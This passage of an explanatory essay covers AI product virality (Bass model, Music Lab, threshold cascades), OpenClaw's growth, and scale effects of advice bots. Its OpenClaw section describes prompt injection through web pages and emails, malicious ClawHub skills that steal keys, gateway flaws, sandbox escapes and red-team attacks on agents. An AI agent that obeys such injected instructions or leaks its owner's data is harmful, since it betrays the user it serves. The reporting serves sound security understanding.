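On day ten the two products look the same, and even a forecaster with perfect records couldn't confidently tell them apart. Small errors in q also matter. If q were 0.4 instead of 0.3, the second product would have 6.9 million users on day 20, about five times as many. Before a launch the forecaster has no records and must guess p, q and M from other products, which may have spread in different ways. OpenAI's staff were in that position when they placed their bets, and Turley's changes of mind over the first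 four days were reasonable, because the curve could still have flattened at any point.

Forecasts improve once a product has a longer history, but they can still be wrong. OpenAI's guesses before ChatGPT's launch in 2022, as recounted by The Verge, were mostly between 20 and 100 times too low after five days. A later projection was too high. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, says that ChatGPT was approaching a billion weekly users seven months later than OpenAI had projected. Growth had slowed in the autumn of 2025 after users reacted badly to a new model, GPT-5, and competition increased.

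Almost immediately afterwards, ChatGPT added about 200 million weekly users in two months. The Bass model can't produce a second spurt like that with a fixed market size M, but the market changes whenever the developer changes the product. Asianet Newsable's *ChatGPT Tops 1B Weekly Users As OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.6* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI lifted the limit on text messages for free accounts and gave them a better model, which may explain part of the increase. The Bass model also counts each adopter once and assumes that nobody stops using the product, whereas a count of weekly users falls when people lose interest.

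### When each user brings in others

Imitation can be easier to picture by following it from one user to the next. Suppose each user brings in R others on average. One initial user leads to R more, who bring in R² more, and so on. If R is below 1, each round is smaller than the last and the total is:

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

If each user brings in an average of R new users, one initial user leads to 10 users in all when R is 0.90 and 100 when R is 0.99. This 10% increase in R multiplies the total by ten. If R is above 1, each round of new users is on average larger than the last, and growth can continue until users can no longer find anyone new to bring in.

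R is the product of several quantities that are hard to measure separately. If one user in ten posts a screenshot and 200 people see each one, every user reaches 20 people on average. If 4.5% of those people try the product, R is 0.90, and if 4.95% do, it is 0.99. A launch announcement that attracts 10,000 people would lead to 100,000 users in the first case and a million in the second. The first total matches the highest guess in The Atlantic's account, and the second matches the number of users ChatGPT reached in five days. The sharing figures are invented, and ChatGPT's R was probably well above 1 at first, but the example shows how a difference of less than half a percentage point in the share of people who try a product can change its total number of users tenfold.

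This is also why a small change in access can have a large effect. A sign-up form that puts off one person in ten would reduce R from 0.99 to about 0.89, and the total number of users per initial user from 100 to about 9. If OpenAI had launched the same model with a waiting list, it could plausibly have had the quiet research preview it expected.

A private test is a poor way to measure R. OpenAI had given ChatGPT to about 50 friends and relatives of the team. Liam Fedus, a researcher on the team, recalls that about 10% of them used it every day. That is about five people, so even if the testers had been typical of the public, the true share could easily have been between 3% and 22%. Two testers reportedly talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day, which the team later saw as a sign of its potential. But the test could show at most how much these people liked ChatGPT. It couldn't show how many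 strangers would try it after seeing a screenshot, because there were no public screenshots yet and strangers had no way to join.

Luck also matters, because R is only an average. Some users tell nobody about a product, and a few have a million followers. A common version of the calculation assumes that the number of new users each user brings in varies randomly around an average of 1.1. A chain that starts with one user then still dies out about 82% of the time, but it is very unlikely to die out if it starts with 50. A well-known company can therefore count on getting past this stage, while an unknown programmer with an equally good product may not.

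### The same songs in eight worlds

ChatGPT launched only once, so nobody can check whether it would have become as popular if, for example, its first Japanese users had not tried it that evening. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts found a way to repeat a launch several times. They set up a website called Music Lab, where 14,341 people, mostly from a site popular with teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked.

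The researchers assigned visitors at random to an independent group or to one of eight "worlds". People in the independent group saw only the names of the songs and bands. People in a world also saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every world began with no downloads and developed separately, so the same 48 songs competed eight times in front of similar audiences. The researchers ran the experiment twice, with about 7,000 people each time. In the first run, the songs appeared in random order. In the second, visitors to a world saw them listed from most to least popular, which made other people's choices much harder to ignore.

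Seeing other people's choices made success more unequal and less predictable. Popular songs took a larger share of downloads in the worlds, where listeners saw those choices, than in the independent group. A song's share also varied more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Both effects were stronger in the second run, when the songs appeared in order of popularity.

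Quality still had some effect. The songs that did best in the independent group rarely did badly elsewhere, and the worst rarely did well, but most songs in between could end up almost anywhere. Watts later described a song called "Lockdown" that ranked 26th of 48 in the independent group, first in one world and 40th in another. The song and the kind of audience were the same in each case. The rankings differed because the first few visitors happened to download different songs, and their choices influenced later visitors.

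This is a more serious obstacle to forecasting than a lack of data. The independent group resembles a very large private product test, in which thousands of people give their honest opinions without seeing anyone else's. A developer with those results could have ruled out some outcomes, but even better market research could not have shown that "Lockdown" would come first in one world, because nothing about the song determined that.

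This probably applies less to ChatGPT than the experiment suggests. Visitors were choosing between free songs of roughly the same kind and had little reason to care if they chose badly. ChatGPT had few close rivals in December 2022, and people wouldn't keep using a chatbot for work for months just because strangers had recommended it. In a follow-up published in 2008, Salganik and Watts secretly reversed the download counts, so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. Some songs benefited from the deception for a long time, but the best ones gradually recovered, and visitors downloaded fewer songs overall. Imitation may well explain why people tried ChatGPT so quickly, but so many kept using it because it was useful.

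### The releases that stayed small

Sudden popularity is rare, but famous cases like ChatGPT can make it seem common. Most of the models on Hugging Face never reach even 200 downloads. ChatGPT is the subject of books, podcasts and anniversary articles because it succeeded, and chatbots with few users don't get that coverage. OpenClaw's growth is likewise famous partly because hardly any hobby project grows like that.

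The Bass model has a similar bias. Bass tested it on eleven household goods, such as refrigerators and clothes dryers, all of which had caught on. In his equation, every product with a p above zero eventually reaches its whole market, so it can represent a product that attracts some early users and then disappears only as one with a very small market. Forecasts that use values of p and q from past successes will make the next release look more promising than it is.

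Selection bias also weakens explanations of ChatGPT's success. Free access, a chat window and output worth sharing may all have helped, but many failed products had them too. Measuring how much each one matters requires comparing successes with failures, and records of failures are scarce.

Rare events are hard to predict even with a good test. Suppose that 100 out of a million releases will become enormously popular, and that a test flags 90% of them and only 1% of the others. It would flag 90 hits and about 10,000 other releases, so fewer than one warning in a hundred would be right. Developers could reasonably ignore such a warning, including most of those whose releases would become hits.

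It was therefore reasonable for OpenAI's staff to guess low. Their earlier launches had been much quieter, and Fedus knew how many general-purpose chatbots had failed before. But in the polls they each gave a single number, which is a poor description of a risk like this. If a release has a 99% chance of attracting 30,000 users and a 1% chance of attracting 100 million, 30,000 is the best guess and will nearly always be right. Yet the average outcome is more than a million users, and almost all of that average comes from the 1% case, which the best guess leaves out.

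## OpenClaw: a hobby project that became a widely used AI agent

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, wrote the first version of OpenClaw over a weekend in November 2025. He had sold a software company for more than $100 million in 2021 and was semi-retired until new AI coding tools drew him back, according to Hindustan Times' *This Viral AI Project Went From Side Hustle to Coveted Prize*. By mid-February 2026, Willison (2026) noted, the project had 196,000 GitHub stars, which users give to bookmark projects they like. The program was copied and also repurposed, as companies soon adopted it even though Steinberger had designed it for one person.

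### How OpenClaw works

OpenClaw has no language model of its own. It runs continuously on the user's computer and connects a messaging app, a language model and the computer's files and software. Wang, Ba and colleagues (2026), in *Security of OpenClaw Agents*, describe its parts in detail. Suppose the user sends it a WhatsApp message asking it to move a dentist's appointment:

1. The gateway, which manages OpenClaw's connections, receives the message and passes it to the part of the program that runs the agent.
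2. The agent adds the conversation so far and what it has stored about the user, and sends everything to a language model. The user chooses the model, which can be a commercial one such as Claude or one that runs on the same computer.
3. The model replies with an action, such as reading the calendar or opening the dentist's website, and OpenClaw carries it out.
4. OpenClaw sends the result back to the model, which chooses the next action.

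The last two steps repeat until the model treats the task as finished or the user intervenes. The default settings in March 2026 put no limit on the number of rounds, according to *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how AI agents are designed. OpenClaw also checks at regular intervals for things to do, so it can read files, browse the web and send emails while its user is asleep, as United Nations University's *The Lobster in the Machine* explains.

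OpenClaw's long-term memory includes two plain text files. One describes the agent's personality and rules, and the other contains what it has learned. OpenClaw loads both every time it starts, so anyone who adds a sentence to either file can influence everything the agent does afterwards.

Users can extend OpenClaw with add-ons called skills. A skill consists of a description of when to use it, instructions in ordinary language and any scripts it needs. People share skills on a site called ClawHub, which had about 5,700 in early February and more than 40,000 by April. At first, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish one.

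The agent has the same powers over the computer as the person who installed it. It can ask for confirmation before running a command or deleting a file, but the user can tell it to always allow that type of action. According to Li and colleagues, Microsoft's security assessment found that most users chose this option. Li and colleagues also report that OpenClaw stored passwords and access keys unencrypted.

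The most serious weakness is prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions for the model in a web page, email or document. The model receives this text together with the user's request and can't reliably distinguish the hidden instructions from the user's. In a chatbot, the result may be a bad answer, but OpenClaw could email its owner's tax return to a stranger. Such a leak requires access to private data, exposure to text written by outsiders and a way to send information out, all of which an assistant needs to handle somebody's email. Security researchers call this combination the "lethal trifecta".

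### From a WhatsApp relay to OpenAI

Steinberger's prototype relayed WhatsApp messages to Anthropic's model Claude, and he soon named it Clawd, or Clawdbot, as a pun on the model's name. It attracted modest attention for two months. Anthropic's lawyers then asked him to reconsider the name. On 27 January 2026 he changed it to Moltbot, which he and other users had picked in a Discord chat, and two or three days later to OpenClaw. He wrote on the OpenClaw blog that the project by then had more than 100,000 GitHub stars and had drawn two million visitors in a week. Li and colleagues put its fastest growth at about 17,000 stars a day, around 30 January.

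Li and colleagues attribute the surge largely to the messaging apps, which let people without programming skills use an agent through an interface they already knew. Installing OpenClaw was harder, and a columnist who used it from the start recalls struggling with the command line in Xataka's *Hace un año instalé OpenClaw y he matado más agentes que Tamagotchis*. He thinks it succeeded because it was free when comparable agents charged, though users still had to pay for the language model unless they ran their own. Demand for computers to run it on was so high that higher-memory versions of Apple's Mac mini sold out.

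Steinberger had not prepared for any of this. Users emailed him expecting a support team, and he had to explain that he worked alone. He was losing up to $10,000 a month on the server, and cryptocurrency promoters briefly hijacked his accounts. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he had nearly deleted the project, according to Fortune (2026). If he had expected it to become so popular, he would probably have arranged help and funding in advance.

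His own account is consistent with this. On his website, steipete.me, he wrote in February that he had never expected his "playground project" to attract so much attention, and that he had aimed to have fun and inspire people. He now wanted to build an agent "even my mum can use", which he said would need much more thought about safety. In an interview reposted by Longport, he said it was difficult to make OpenClaw easy enough for her to install while keeping it fun for people who like to tinker.

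The same statement announced that he was joining OpenAI and that a foundation would take over the project. Meta and xAI had also held talks with him. He said he chose OpenAI because it gave stronger guarantees that OpenClaw would stay independent.

### China, companies and the foundation

OpenClaw spread quickly in China, where people paired it with Chinese models such as DeepSeek and connected it to local messaging apps. By mid-February the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology had warned that badly configured open source agents could expose users to cyberattacks and data breaches, according to Outlook Business' *Peter Steinberger*. The ministry did not ban the software. Despite the warning, traffic from Chinese internet addresses rose in March to about 15 times February's level, people in Shenzhen queued to have OpenClaw installed, and Chinese media wrote of a "lobster craze",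 after the project's mascot.

On 3 March OpenClaw overtook React, a tool for building websites, as the most-starred software project on GitHub. It had 335,000 stars by 24 March and about 388,000 by 26 August, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026). Most of the growth in stars therefore came within two months of the surge.

The number of users is much less certain. Li and colleagues put it at more than three million a month in late April. In July the OpenClaw Foundation claimed 4.5 million new "claws" a week. The foundation didn't define this figure, but it probably includes reinstallations, automated downloads or agents tried only once, since that rate would produce about 117 million new claws in six months.

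Modified versions such as NanoClaw, ZeroClaw and PicoClaw appeared within two weeks of the surge. Li and colleagues later classified more than 50 derivatives and found that their makers had mostly changed the security, the way the agent carries out tasks, or where it runs. Many made these changes to address the parts of OpenClaw that made it risky. Large companies then built on OpenClaw too. Nvidia released NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw inside a more secure environment, Microsoft used OpenClaw's code in an assistant for businesses, and Xiaomi and LG built their own agents on it.

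The foundation became an American non-profit and announced its first ten full-time staff in July. Until then volunteers had run the project, and Osawa and Drew's *OpenClaw Struggles to Grow Up After Overnight Success* describes them as torn between keeping it an experiment and making it a tool that companies could rely on. The foundation promises neutrality among AI companies, but Steinberger, who still makes the main decisions, especially the technical ones, works for OpenAI, one of the foundation's major donors. The best protection for users who distrust that arrangement is the MIT licence, which lets anyone continue the project separately.

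Version 2.0 came out on 30 August. According to *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally* (Rudolph, 2026), it combined more than 16,000 proposed changes from 933 contributors, 569 of them new to the project. The team had published 106 releases in 230 days, but this one took almost seven weeks because the volume of work had outgrown both the software and the release process.

### Moltbook, the social network for agents

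On 28 January 2026, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a discussion site where AI agents could post and comment but people could only read. He said his OpenClaw agent had built the site and no human had written any of its code. Screenshots of agents apparently talking to each other drew more attention to OpenClaw, whose popularity peaked that week.

Moltbook claimed 1.5 million registered agents within 72 hours. Gal Nagli, a researcher at the security company Wiz, found that they belonged to only about 17,000 people, an average of 88 each. He also found that one agent could register hundreds of thousands of accounts because the site didn't limit the rate of sign-ups, so the total doesn't show how many agents were actually using the site.

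Wiz could count the owners because Moltbook had left its database open to anyone who knew where to look. The database contained about 1.5 million access tokens, which work like passwords for the agents' accounts, as well as private messages between agents and about 35,000 email addresses. Anyone who found the database could have used a token to post as somebody else's agent. Moltbook secured the database within hours of hearing from Wiz.

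Six academic papers on OpenClaw and Moltbook appeared within two weeks. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research*, review them, and none of the results they describe is a direct measurement of how much of the content agents produced on their own initiative. Three findings bear on the question:

- One study collected 39,026 posts from 14,490 agents. That is about 1% of the number Moltbook claimed, though the study covered only part of the site.
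- Moltbook scheduled agents to visit about every four hours. Another study looked for that rhythm in the posts and found no reliable sign of it. Posts prompted by people would produce this result, but so would agents that ran on different schedules.
- The same study found that most comments never received a reply, and that replies came within seconds when they came at all. Conversations on Reddit went much deeper and lasted longer. Replies within seconds are hard for a person to write, so software probably produced those, although a person could still have told the agent what to say.

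Owners wrote their agents' personalities and could tell them what to post on Moltbook, and outsiders could take over accounts. Dramatic posts there, including the manifestos against humanity that attracted a lot of engagement, are therefore poor evidence of what an agent would do unprompted.

The risks to the agents' owners are better documented. The earliest study, by Michael Riegler and Sushant Gautam of the Simula Research Laboratory in Norway, examined 22,614 posts and comments from the site's first three days and found 506 attempts at prompt injection, or about one in every 45 items. Some of the agents had access to their owners' email and files, but the study did not measure how many attempts succeeded. Cryptocurrency activity made up 19.3% of the content. Meta later bought the site.

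### Exposed, exploitable and harmed

The published figures on OpenClaw's security range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands because they count different things.

| What the figure counts | Number | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| Control panels open to the internet | more than 15,200 | SecurityScorecard, early February 2026, via Weidener and colleagues |
| Installations open to the internet | 42,000 | Xataka, which names neither the counter nor the date |
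| Installations open to the internet | about 500,000 | Checks in late March, via Li and colleagues |
| Installations with significant security risks | more than 30,000 | Same period, via Li and colleagues |
| Installations that a known attack could take over | more than 15,000 | Same period, via Li and colleagues |
| Malicious skills on ClawHub | 341 of 2,857 | Koi Security's first audit, February |
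| Malicious skills on ClawHub | 1,184 | Later reports, via Li and colleagues |

An exposed installation is one that a stranger can contact over the internet, though not necessarily break into. About 3% of the exposed installations in the March figures were open to a known attack that would let an intruder run commands on the computer. The rise from 15,200 to 500,000 in under two months partly reflects growth, but the scanning methods probably also differed, so the two counts can't be used to calculate a growth rate.

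The counts also leave out computers that were at risk without being exposed. One flaw, with a severity score of 8.8 out of 10, affected people who had kept the gateway closed to outsiders. If they visited a malicious web page, the page could use their browser to contact the gateway from inside their own computer. The gateway trusted local connections and didn't limit login attempts, so the page could keep guessing until it got in and then take over the agent. Another flaw, scored 9.9, let a program connecting to the gateway declare itself an administrator.

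Steinberger gave the fullest count of reported flaws on the OpenClaw blog. People submitted 1,309 security reports on GitHub between 10 January and 30 April. The maintainers published 535 of them and closed 746 as invalid. Of the 109 reports labelled critical, they closed 95. Li and colleagues, using public trackers, found just over 100 published advisories by April and treated nine new entries in four days in March as a peak. Steinberger's figures average nearly five published advisories a day, so the trackers must have missed most of them.

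The maintainers themselves decided which reports were invalid, often because OpenClaw was working as intended. Steinberger mocks reports that treat the agent's ability to run commands as a flaw. He is right that this isn't a programming error, but intended behaviour can harm users who don't understand what they have installed as much as a bug can. The reports also took up a great deal of time. AI tools make it easy to produce technical-sounding reports of flaws that don't exist, and finding a flaw in such a famous project helps a researcher's career.

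Koi Security found that about 12% of the skills it audited were malicious. Some displayed a fake error message with instructions to fix it by pasting in a command, which installed a program that steals browser passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. One skill presented as a weather assistant stole the keys that OpenClaw used to access language models. Cisco found that 26% of about 31,000 public agent skills had at least one vulnerability, a figure cited by Wang and colleagues, but this mostly reflects careless work that attackers could exploit rather than skills designed to cause harm.

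None of these figures counts victims. In February the security company Hudson Rock reported the first confirmed theft of a user's OpenClaw configuration. It is unknown how many people installed the malicious skills or what they lost. The documented harm is far smaller than the exposure and doesn't establish harm on a societal scale. However, people whose agent leaked a password may never have connected the theft with OpenClaw.

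### Design, users and repairs

Some of OpenClaw's security problems would have existed however many people used it. The model couldn't distinguish its owner's instructions from an attacker's, the gateway trusted anything on the same computer, the access keys were unencrypted, and ClawHub accepted skills from almost anyone. These weaknesses came from building a tool for one technically skilled person on one machine. Steinberger says OpenClaw is meant for "one trusted person per agent", and that anyone who shares an agent also shares access to everything the agent can reach.

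OpenClaw's popularity made those weaknesses worth attacking. Few criminals would write hundreds of malicious skills for a program with a few hundred users, most of them programmers who might read the code first. It also brought in people who didn't know what they were agreeing to. In *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents* (Goldman, 2026), Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University said that OpenClaw's documentation tried to keep users alert, but that most average users were unlikely to understand the problems fully. He thought it fortunate that hobbyists were trying it before large companies did, but by the end of April companies were already running OpenClaw in their daily operations.

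Blame for the exposed installations is harder to assign. SecurityScorecard attributed them to a default setting that accepted connections from any network. Li and colleagues, who examined the March version, found that the default accepted connections only from the same computer and that users or their hosting set-ups had changed the setting. Both may be right if the default changed between February and March. In that case, the project was largely at fault for the early exposures, and the later ones mostly came from how people installed it.

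The test *Agents of Chaos* led to a similar dispute. Twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and got them to fail badly. Steinberger objected that the researchers had turned off the guardrails and given the agents broad access, then presented the results as what ordinary users would get. His objection is reasonable if someone uses the test to estimate how often a default installation fails. But so many users tell the agent to stop asking for permission that an agent with few restrictions is not unusual.

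The project could fix far more once Steinberger had help. By the end of April the maintainers had fixed faults in how OpenClaw checked identities and permissions, and had closed ways of escaping its sandbox. They had also moved many functions out of the core program, which gave attackers fewer ways in, and had begun to keep passwords out of the agent's conversations and logs. Steinberger had previously made releases alone, but a second person now worked on them too, and each one needed sign-off. VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, began to check the skills on ClawHub. Scanning also made more work for the team, which closed more than 700 moderation cases in one month. About 460 of those were appeals from authors whose skills the scanner had wrongly flagged.

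Tighter security also made OpenClaw less pleasant to use. Users complained when the maintainers restricted which files the agent could reach, but loosening the restrictions risked an incident. Steinberger acknowledged that some fixes removed features for people who ran OpenClaw safely on a single machine, to protect companies and groups that used it in ways he hadn't designed it for.

As with open-weight models, fixes reach only the copies and derivatives whose owners adopt them. Even an up-to-date copy remains vulnerable to prompt injection, which Steinberger called an unsolved problem in January. In November 2026, a security consultant's TechRadar article, *OpenClaw is creating a new privileged access problem for security teams*, still listed prompt injection among the main dangers, along with malicious skills and the concentration of so much access in one program. The maintainers can reduce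 that access, but each reduction also removes something the agent can do for its owner, such as answering an email or booking a table.

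## Peer influence and effects that appear only with many users

OpenClaw's weaknesses were present even in a single copy, but some effects of an AI system appear only when many people use it, or when people who know each other do. A developer who tests the system on separate individuals won't find these effects.

### The Indulging Advice Bot

Critch and Russell invented the story of the Indulging Advice Bot to show how this could happen. The bot helps people talk about their stress. In a six-month beta test, users report large benefits and almost never regret using it, so its developers release an open source version that works without an internet connection. It goes viral, and eventually more than half of people aged 20 to 30 use it regularly.

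The bot often advises users to get some distance from whatever is causing them stress. Someone who is the only one of their friends to hear this may think about quitting a job or dropping out of college, then forget about it. In the story, people discover that their friends are considering the same thing because the bot gave them the same advice. That makes leaving feel more acceptable, and groups of friends leave their jobs and colleges together, which hurts public education and raises unemployment.

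The beta test couldn't have shown this because it hadn't recruited whole groups of friends. Running it for longer, or with a hundred thousand strangers, wouldn't have fixed that. The testers could still have been right about the bot, since it may well have helped people who used it alone.

Friends influence whether someone starts using the bot and, later, whether that person acts on its advice. Download counts reflect their influence on adoption, which is all that the Bass model of imitation covers. Their influence on action can increase the harm without adding users, and the developer may have no record of it. The two effects multiply, so if friends double both the number of users and the share who follow the advice, four times as many people follow it.

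The friends in the story also have less evidence than they think. If five people separately conclude that they should leave their jobs, each has some reason to take the others' opinions seriously, but if they all got the idea from the same bot, they are only hearing its opinion repeated. They may not notice this, because a friend who says "I've been thinking of leaving too" might not mention where the idea came from.

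### How one person can change what a hundred do

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) developed a simple model of decisions that depend on how many other people have already made them. He defined a person's threshold as the proportion of a group who would have to act before that person did, which is the point at which the benefits of joining in begin to exceed the drawbacks. His main example was a riot, where the risk of arrest falls as the crowd grows, but he also applied the idea to strikes, going to college and walking out of a boring lecture.

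Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square. One has a threshold of 0 and will riot even if nobody else does. Another has a threshold of 1, another 2, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

He then replaced the person with threshold 1 with someone whose threshold was 2. The first person still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be the second, so the riot ends with one rioter. The average threshold rises only from 49.50 to 49.51. A newspaper would probably describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, though 99 of the 100 people are the same.

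The general rule is:

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]

- r(t) is the share of the group that has joined by step t.
- F(x) is the share of people whose threshold is x or lower.

If 60% of people have joined, for example, everyone with a threshold of 60% or less will take part at the next step. The process stops when the people taking part are exactly those whose thresholds have been met. Predicting where it will stop requires knowing how the thresholds are distributed, which a survey of average attitudes doesn't show.

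The same arithmetic explains how the Indulging Advice Bot's test could go wrong. Suppose five friends have thresholds of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 4 for leaving their jobs, so the most willing would leave if one other did. Nobody leaves, because nobody will go first. Now suppose the bot lowers each user's threshold by one. If a test gives the bot to one member in each of five such groups, a different member each time, only one tester resigns. That tester is the most willing friend in their group, and the next most willing still needs to see two others leave. If all five friends in a group use the bot, their thresholds become 0, 1, 2, 3 and 3, and all five leave. The bot's effect on each user's willingness is the same in both cases, but 20% of the testers resign and 100% of the later users do.

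Granovetter didn't test his model on real crowds, and real people don't act exactly at their thresholds, as it assumes. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) questioned this assumption in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, using computer simulations in which people sometimes joined a little early, held back or dropped out. With a moderate amount of randomness, someone with a threshold of 2 who saw one person rioting had a 45% chance of joining, instead of none. The absence of a person with threshold 1 then mattered much less, and the unpredictability that Granovetter described largely disappeared.

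Their result makes it less likely that one unusual person will decide what a large population does, but it doesn't make large effects less likely. Macy and Evtushenko also found that randomness can start a cascade in a group with no natural instigator, and that the effects of chance behaviour are much larger in larger groups. A bot with millions of users would reach many groups in which one impulsive member is enough to start a cascade.

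### Why advice reaches whole groups of friends

People who know each other often change their behaviour at about the same time. In 2008 Nicholas Christakis and James Fowler reported that, among 12,067 people in a long-running American health study, connected groups had stopped smoking together. This is the same pattern as with the Indulging Advice Bot, except that the result was good. But friends tend to resemble each other, and they may all have seen the same advertisement or faced the same rise in cigarette prices, so such studies can't easily show that one person's choice caused another's.

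In *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment*, Centola (2010) avoided the problem by assigning people their contacts at random. The 1,528 participants joined an online health community under invented user names, and each was matched with six or eight "health buddies", whom they couldn't contact directly. When a buddy signed up for a new health forum, the participant received an email inviting them to do the same. Nobody outside the experiment knew of the forum or could join it, so advertising and news coverage couldn't affect the result.

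Centola compared two kinds of network. In the clustered kind, a person's buddies were often each other's buddies. In the random kind, everyone had the same number of buddies, but these rarely had any buddies in common. Random connections should help a disease or news spread, because one contact is enough and each new contact leads somewhere new. But clustered connections should help if people want encouragement from several others before they act.

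Over six paired trials, an average of 53.77% of people in the clustered networks joined the forum, compared with 38.26% in the random networks, and the forum spread more than four times as fast in the clustered networks. People were significantly more likely to join after a second email than after one, and a third helped a little more. Extra emails also made those who joined more likely to return to the forum. Fewer than 15% came back after joining on one email, compared with more than 30% after two and 40% after three.

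For an advice bot, this could strengthen both kinds of peer influence at once. If people are more likely to adopt the bot and keep using it when several of their friends do, its users will include many complete groups of friends in which everyone hears the same advice. A beta test that recruits unconnected people therefore misses the effect, and its users differ from the people who would adopt the bot after release.

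But joining a free forum is much easier than leaving a job. Centola expected people to need even more encouragement for difficult changes, such as going on a diet. His participants were also strangers, and he thought real friendships would probably strengthen the effect, but the experiment couldn't test that. ChatGPT's early growth looks somewhat different, because people could try it after seeing one screenshot from a stranger. A product can spread quickly through strangers even if its influence over serious decisions depends on friends.

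Evidence about chatbots themselves is less direct. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed Danish workers in 11 occupations and found that 83% used chatbots where their employer encouraged it, compared with 47% elsewhere. But employers who encourage chatbots may employ people who would have used them anyway, and encouragement from an employer isn't peer influence. Grok's public picture edits are closer to peer influence because users could see that other people's requests had worked, but users were not randomly assigned to see those edits.

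### A million people in Central Park

Giving many users the same advice can cause trouble even if they never influence one another. In an example from Critch and Russell, a bot persuades one person to spend a lunch break in New York's Central Park, and the person has a relaxing walk. If a million copies of the bot persuade a million people to go at once, the park becomes overcrowded. The advice is equally sensible in every conversation, so Critch and Russell want AI systems to be scope-sensitive.

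Common advice also makes the total harder to predict. Suppose a bot has N users and each has a probability p of going to the park on a given day. The average number of visitors is Np, and the variance, which measures how much the number changes from day to day, is:

Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)c]

Here c is the correlation between any two users' decisions. It is 0 if they decide independently and 1 if they always do the same thing. Each user's own decision contributes p(1 − p) to the variance, and their correlation with each of the N − 1 other users adds cp(1 − p). With a million users there are so many pairs that even a weak correlation adds more to the variance than the users' own decisions do.

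| | Independent users (c = 0) | Slightly correlated users (c = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 million | 1 million |
| Chance that each goes | 1% | 1% |
| Average visitors per day | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Standard deviation | about 100 | about 9,950 |

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and measures the typical departure from the average. If users decide independently, nearly every day will bring between 9,700 and 10,300 visitors. If their decisions have a correlation of only 0.01, the typical departure is almost as large as the average.

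Ordinary behaviour could easily produce a correlation of 0.01 between users' visits, and even a correlation this small can cause large swings in attendance. Suppose the bot recommends the park every other day, 2% of users follow the recommendation, and nobody goes otherwise. Each user still goes on one day in a hundred on average, and the correlation is almost exactly 0.01, but the park receives about 20,000 visitors one day and none the next.

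A small test would hardly reveal this. With 100 testers, the same correlation increases the standard deviation from 1.0 visitor to 1.4, which is easy to mistake for chance. The correlation becomes the main source of variation only when the number of users is well above 1/c, which is 100 in this case.

A million people would move together mainly because they all consult the same source. Friendship alone has a much smaller effect on the total. If each user's decision were correlated only with those of ten friends, but at a much stronger 0.3, the standard deviation for a million users would only double, to about 200. Influence among friends could still raise p, the share of people who act, and it could spread beyond the original ten.

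Large swings matter most where capacity is limited. A park, a hospital or an employer can often cope with a steady flow of people but not with the same number arriving or leaving at once. By contrast, if every visit to the park cost the city a dollar, the correlation would not change the average cost.

Replacing one model with another can have a similar effect. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Korean participants chose among eleven pension products, saw an AI recommendation and could then change their choice. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo recommended more aggressive portfolios than the company's later GPT-4o. If millions of savers relied on one of these models, an upgrade would shift all their advice in the same direction at once, even if nobody intended to move the market.

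### Small rates and large numbers

When a product has many users, even rare events can also affect a large number of people. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) estimated what percentage of ChatGPT users show signs of distress or unusual attachment in a given week. It didn't give the number of people, but ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users that month.

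| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number among 800 million |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indications of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The rows can't be added together because some users show more than one sign. heise's *ChatGPT*, a news article about the estimates, gives the same figure of 1.2 million but calls them conversations. OpenAI counted users, who may have several conversations each.

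OpenAI warned that its estimates could change materially as its methods improved. It has to accept some false alarms to find a useful share of the worrying conversations. If a detector wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, that would be 400,000 of the 800 million users.

The estimates also don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. In the United States, government surveys find that about one adult in twenty seriously considers suicide each year, so any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are in danger. But the estimates do show how many people a flaw in the model could affect. If it responded badly to only one in a hundred of the 1.2 million users who show signs of being suicidal, that would be 12,000 people a week.

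Improvements reach just as many people. OpenAI estimated that a recent update had reduced undesirable responses in these areas by 65% to 80%. On a set of deliberately difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, the new model behaved as OpenAI wanted 91% of the time, up from 77%. The clinicians who helped judge the responses agreed with one another in only 71% to 77% of cases, so the best response is somewhat uncertain.

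A beta test would probably have missed much of this. If 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, there is about an even chance that none of 1,000 typical users would show them that week. For a group the size of the 50 or so friends and relatives who tried ChatGPT before its launch, the chance that nobody would is about 97%.

OpenAI has since worked on recognising risks that become clear only over time, across many messages. This helps protect individual users, but detecting a group of friends who were all acting on the same advice would require comparing their accounts, which would raise privacy problems.

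### The update that flattered everyone

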